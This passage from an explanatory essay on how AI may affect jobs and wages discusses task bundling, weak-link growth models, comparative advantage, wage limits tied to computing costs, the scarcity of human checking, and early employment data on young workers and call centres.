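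Jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. A firm that automates one of a consultant's twenty tasks still has to employ the consultant, but a firm that automates long-distance driving saves almost all of a truck driver's pay, so it will spend much more to automate the driving. Imas's essay therefore raises more concern about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about consultants, who score higher on most measures of exposure. One reader concluded that consultants could still become more valuable every year and then lose their jobs all at once, because firms have little reason to automate the nineteenth task but a strong reason to automate the twentieth.

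Employers can also regroup tasks into different jobs. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read scans. The hospital could combine the radiologist's remaining work with supervision of the AI, or assign them to separate specialists. This flexibility weakens Amodei's argument, because if ten employees each have a tenth of their old work left, the employer may be able to give all of it to one of them.

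### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. They combine the amounts of work done on different tasks, Y₁ to Yₙ, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. If σ is ½, for instance, the formula becomes

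Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ)

Suppose there are ten tasks, and one worker on each produces 10 units. Total output is 1. If machines then do an unlimited amount of nine tasks, output rises only to 10, because the tenth task limits the total. Amdahl's law sets the same tenfold ceiling for a job that is 90% thinking. But if the other nine workers move to the tenth task, output rises to 100. As long as one essential task needs people, there is valuable work for everyone who can do it. The formula leaves out displaced workers, such as accountants, who may not be able to do it.

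Jones and Tonetti also assume that the list of tasks never grows and that no task goes back from machines to people. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

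If AI continues the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti's model gives annual growth of only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. They describe the numbers as preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". The two forecasts differ so much because growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and past data cannot show when that will be.

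Weak links slow the benefits of AI more than they slow its dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose no weak links remain, because machines do everything better than people. Even then, people could have useful work. The usual argument for this goes back to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Imagine a health service that needs reports and home visits:

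| | Reports in an hour | Visits in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 4 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but it gives up two reports for every visit it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in visits. If the person spends an hour on visits instead of drafting one report, the machine saves 0.4 hours, in which it can draft eight reports.

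The same figures limit the person's pay. Nobody will pay more for four visits than the machine time for them would cost. If a machine-hour costs $100, the wage cannot stay above $40 an hour, and at $1 the limit falls to 40 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in visits and can find work, but may be unable to live on the pay.

Cheap machines also make many goods cheap. At $1 a machine-hour, a report costs five cents, so an hour's wage of 40 cents buys eight reports, as an hour's wage did when a machine-hour cost $100. But wages would buy less of what machines can't make plentiful, such as land in a city. A room that rents for $20 a night would take 50 hours of work.

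The person might not even keep the visits. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logic of comparative advantage can fail when AI performs several consecutive steps. Even if a person is better at the third of five steps, the firm may prefer to have the AI do all five, because passing the work to the person and back takes time.

### Whether wages would fall to the cost of computing

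Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, develops a general version of this limit. He supposes that people learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, the wage for a skill can't exceed

price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

Restrepo measures the second term using the worker's task that takes the most computing to replace. In the health service, that task is visits, and an hour of them takes 0.4 machine-hours to replace.

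He divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, so machines eventually do it, though people may work alongside them. Growth does not require more supplementary work, which might include crafts or live performance. Some of this work could remain entirely human, but it would pay less than the limit, because otherwise somebody would automate it. As computing grows, the share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

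Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. Restrepo argues that total wages would stay at least as high as in a world without AGI. Workers could otherwise move to a zone without it and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. This holds for workers as a group, but individual wages can still fall, because a skill loses its scarcity value when machines learn the last task that needed it. Wages adjust gradually if computing is scarce, but if computing is plentiful and automation is limited by a lack of methods, a wage can drop suddenly when a new method arrives.

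The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the people in the zone have to outbid the owners of machines for it. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but this is little help to a worker who pays rent and owns no land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's paper, that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose if it went further.

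In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. This could happen, for example, if artificial workers multiply faster than the land, factories and power stations they use, because each extra worker, human or artificial, would then add less to output. Barnett's odds are a personal judgement about wages, not living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off through investments and other income. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this view. People without savings would depend on governments to share the gains, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could have enough political power to prevent that.

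One reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon is that machines are still scarce, though this protects wages only while the scarcity lasts. Restrepo puts the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 people. This comparison probably makes machines look scarcer than they are, because estimates for the brain are very uncertain and language models do a lot of paid work with far less computing. Thompson and colleagues add that yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2018. They also cited a best score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more computing, but models have since nearly solved that test.

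Labour income could also hold up if the remaining human work became more valuable. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses only if, roughly, the human share of tasks shrinks faster than the value of each remaining task grows. If the share halves while the value triples, labour income rises by half. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find an intermediate case in which output grows explosively and wages stagnate.

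Some customers want a person to do the work. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet fans still follow human tournaments. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends very far. He imagines an AI therapist with the skills of the best human ones, available at any hour, and asks who would insist on a person. Some patients surely would, but a preference for people supports a good wage only if there are enough such customers for everyone who wants the work, and even in chess very few players make a living from tournaments.

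Law can also keep people in work when a machine is cheaper. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars since 1949, so its petrol stations still employ attendants, while in most other states drivers serve themselves. A legislature could require a human doctor to sign every prescription. Wages in a protected job may still fall if many people who lose other work apply for it. Legislatures can also relax these rules, as Oregon did with its own ban on self-service petrol in 2023.

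### When checking becomes the scarce part

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think that one human task will become more important than the rest. The cost of doing work falls as computing improves, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Agents will therefore produce more and more work that looks right and that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues divide work by these two costs:

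| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Machines can do it safely | Firms are tempted to use machines unchecked |
| Hard to automate | Skilled people do it | People do it by judgement that is hard to measure |

In their view, pay will fall for any measurable work, however prestigious, and rise for people who can judge results or take legal responsibility for them. This fits the earlier example of a ten-hour task, in which checking made up most of the cost of a success.

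They also expect people who can check work well to become rarer. People usually learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will later run short of experienced staff. Experts who record their knowledge to train AI also help build their own replacements. A firm that skips the checks keeps the savings, but its customers or the public may bear much of the damage.

This last point complicates the forecast about pay. If firms can profit by skipping checks, they won't pay checkers well, however useful checking would be. Checking, even if it is the scarce skill, earns a high wage only if customers, insurers or courts make firms pay for their mistakes.

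Cheaper checking would weaken the argument, and it already exists for formal proofs and well-tested programs. AI can also check other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its reports and a second model catches nine out of ten mistakes. Then 1% of reports still contain a mistake. If the second model can't see half of the mistakes and catches nine out of ten of the rest, the figure is 5.5%. Checkers that fail in different ways from the models they check would count against the forecast. So would evidence that juniors can learn judgement from simulated cases, a form of training that Catalini and colleagues propose.

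Greater reliability would weaken the argument further. Hardly anyone checks a calculator, and a firm can inspect a sample of routine work instead of every item. Sampling works less well for rare, disastrous mistakes, because a sample of a hundred will probably miss a mistake that happens once in ten thousand cases. The argument is therefore strongest for long, unusual tasks where a mistake does great harm.

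### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence on jobs so far comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of their tasks.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones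 (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, and the gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. The gap may also count some people twice, because a graduate who becomes an electrician when no firm is hiring junior programmers lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

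Several details fit an explanation based on AI. The gap has widened since 2025, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing jobs. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

Other details make the cause less certain. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves from 18 percentage points to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. This could mean that graduates had other problems, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or that AI is best at knowledge people learn at university. Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic and began losing ground before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that about 13 points of the later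 decline reversed that boom, and another 17 took exposed occupations below their level before the boom.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI diagnosis flawed in a paper about an earlier version of the study, published by the American think tank EIG (2026). One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference, but their measure comes from before 2020 and may miss how the later rise affected office work. They describe their results as early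 indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Studies from other countries are mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Comparing occupations rules out a general slump as the whole explanation, but exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways too. Employers may also have replaced some permanent contracts with temporary ones.

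Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused much of the decline. AI could still have had a modest effect.

Call centres are a more direct test, because answering routine questions is a large part of the job and chatbots can do it. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but the figure is a worldwide total with no comparison group, so better self-service websites or weaker demand could also explain the decline. In the middle-income countries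 that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

In the Philippines, the industry's association says its contact centres and business service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). The association has a reason to sound confident, and its figure covers more than call centres. But the figure doesn't conflict with Revelio's report, which found that the decline began in rich countries. Companies there may be moving some of the remaining calls to places where labour costs less.
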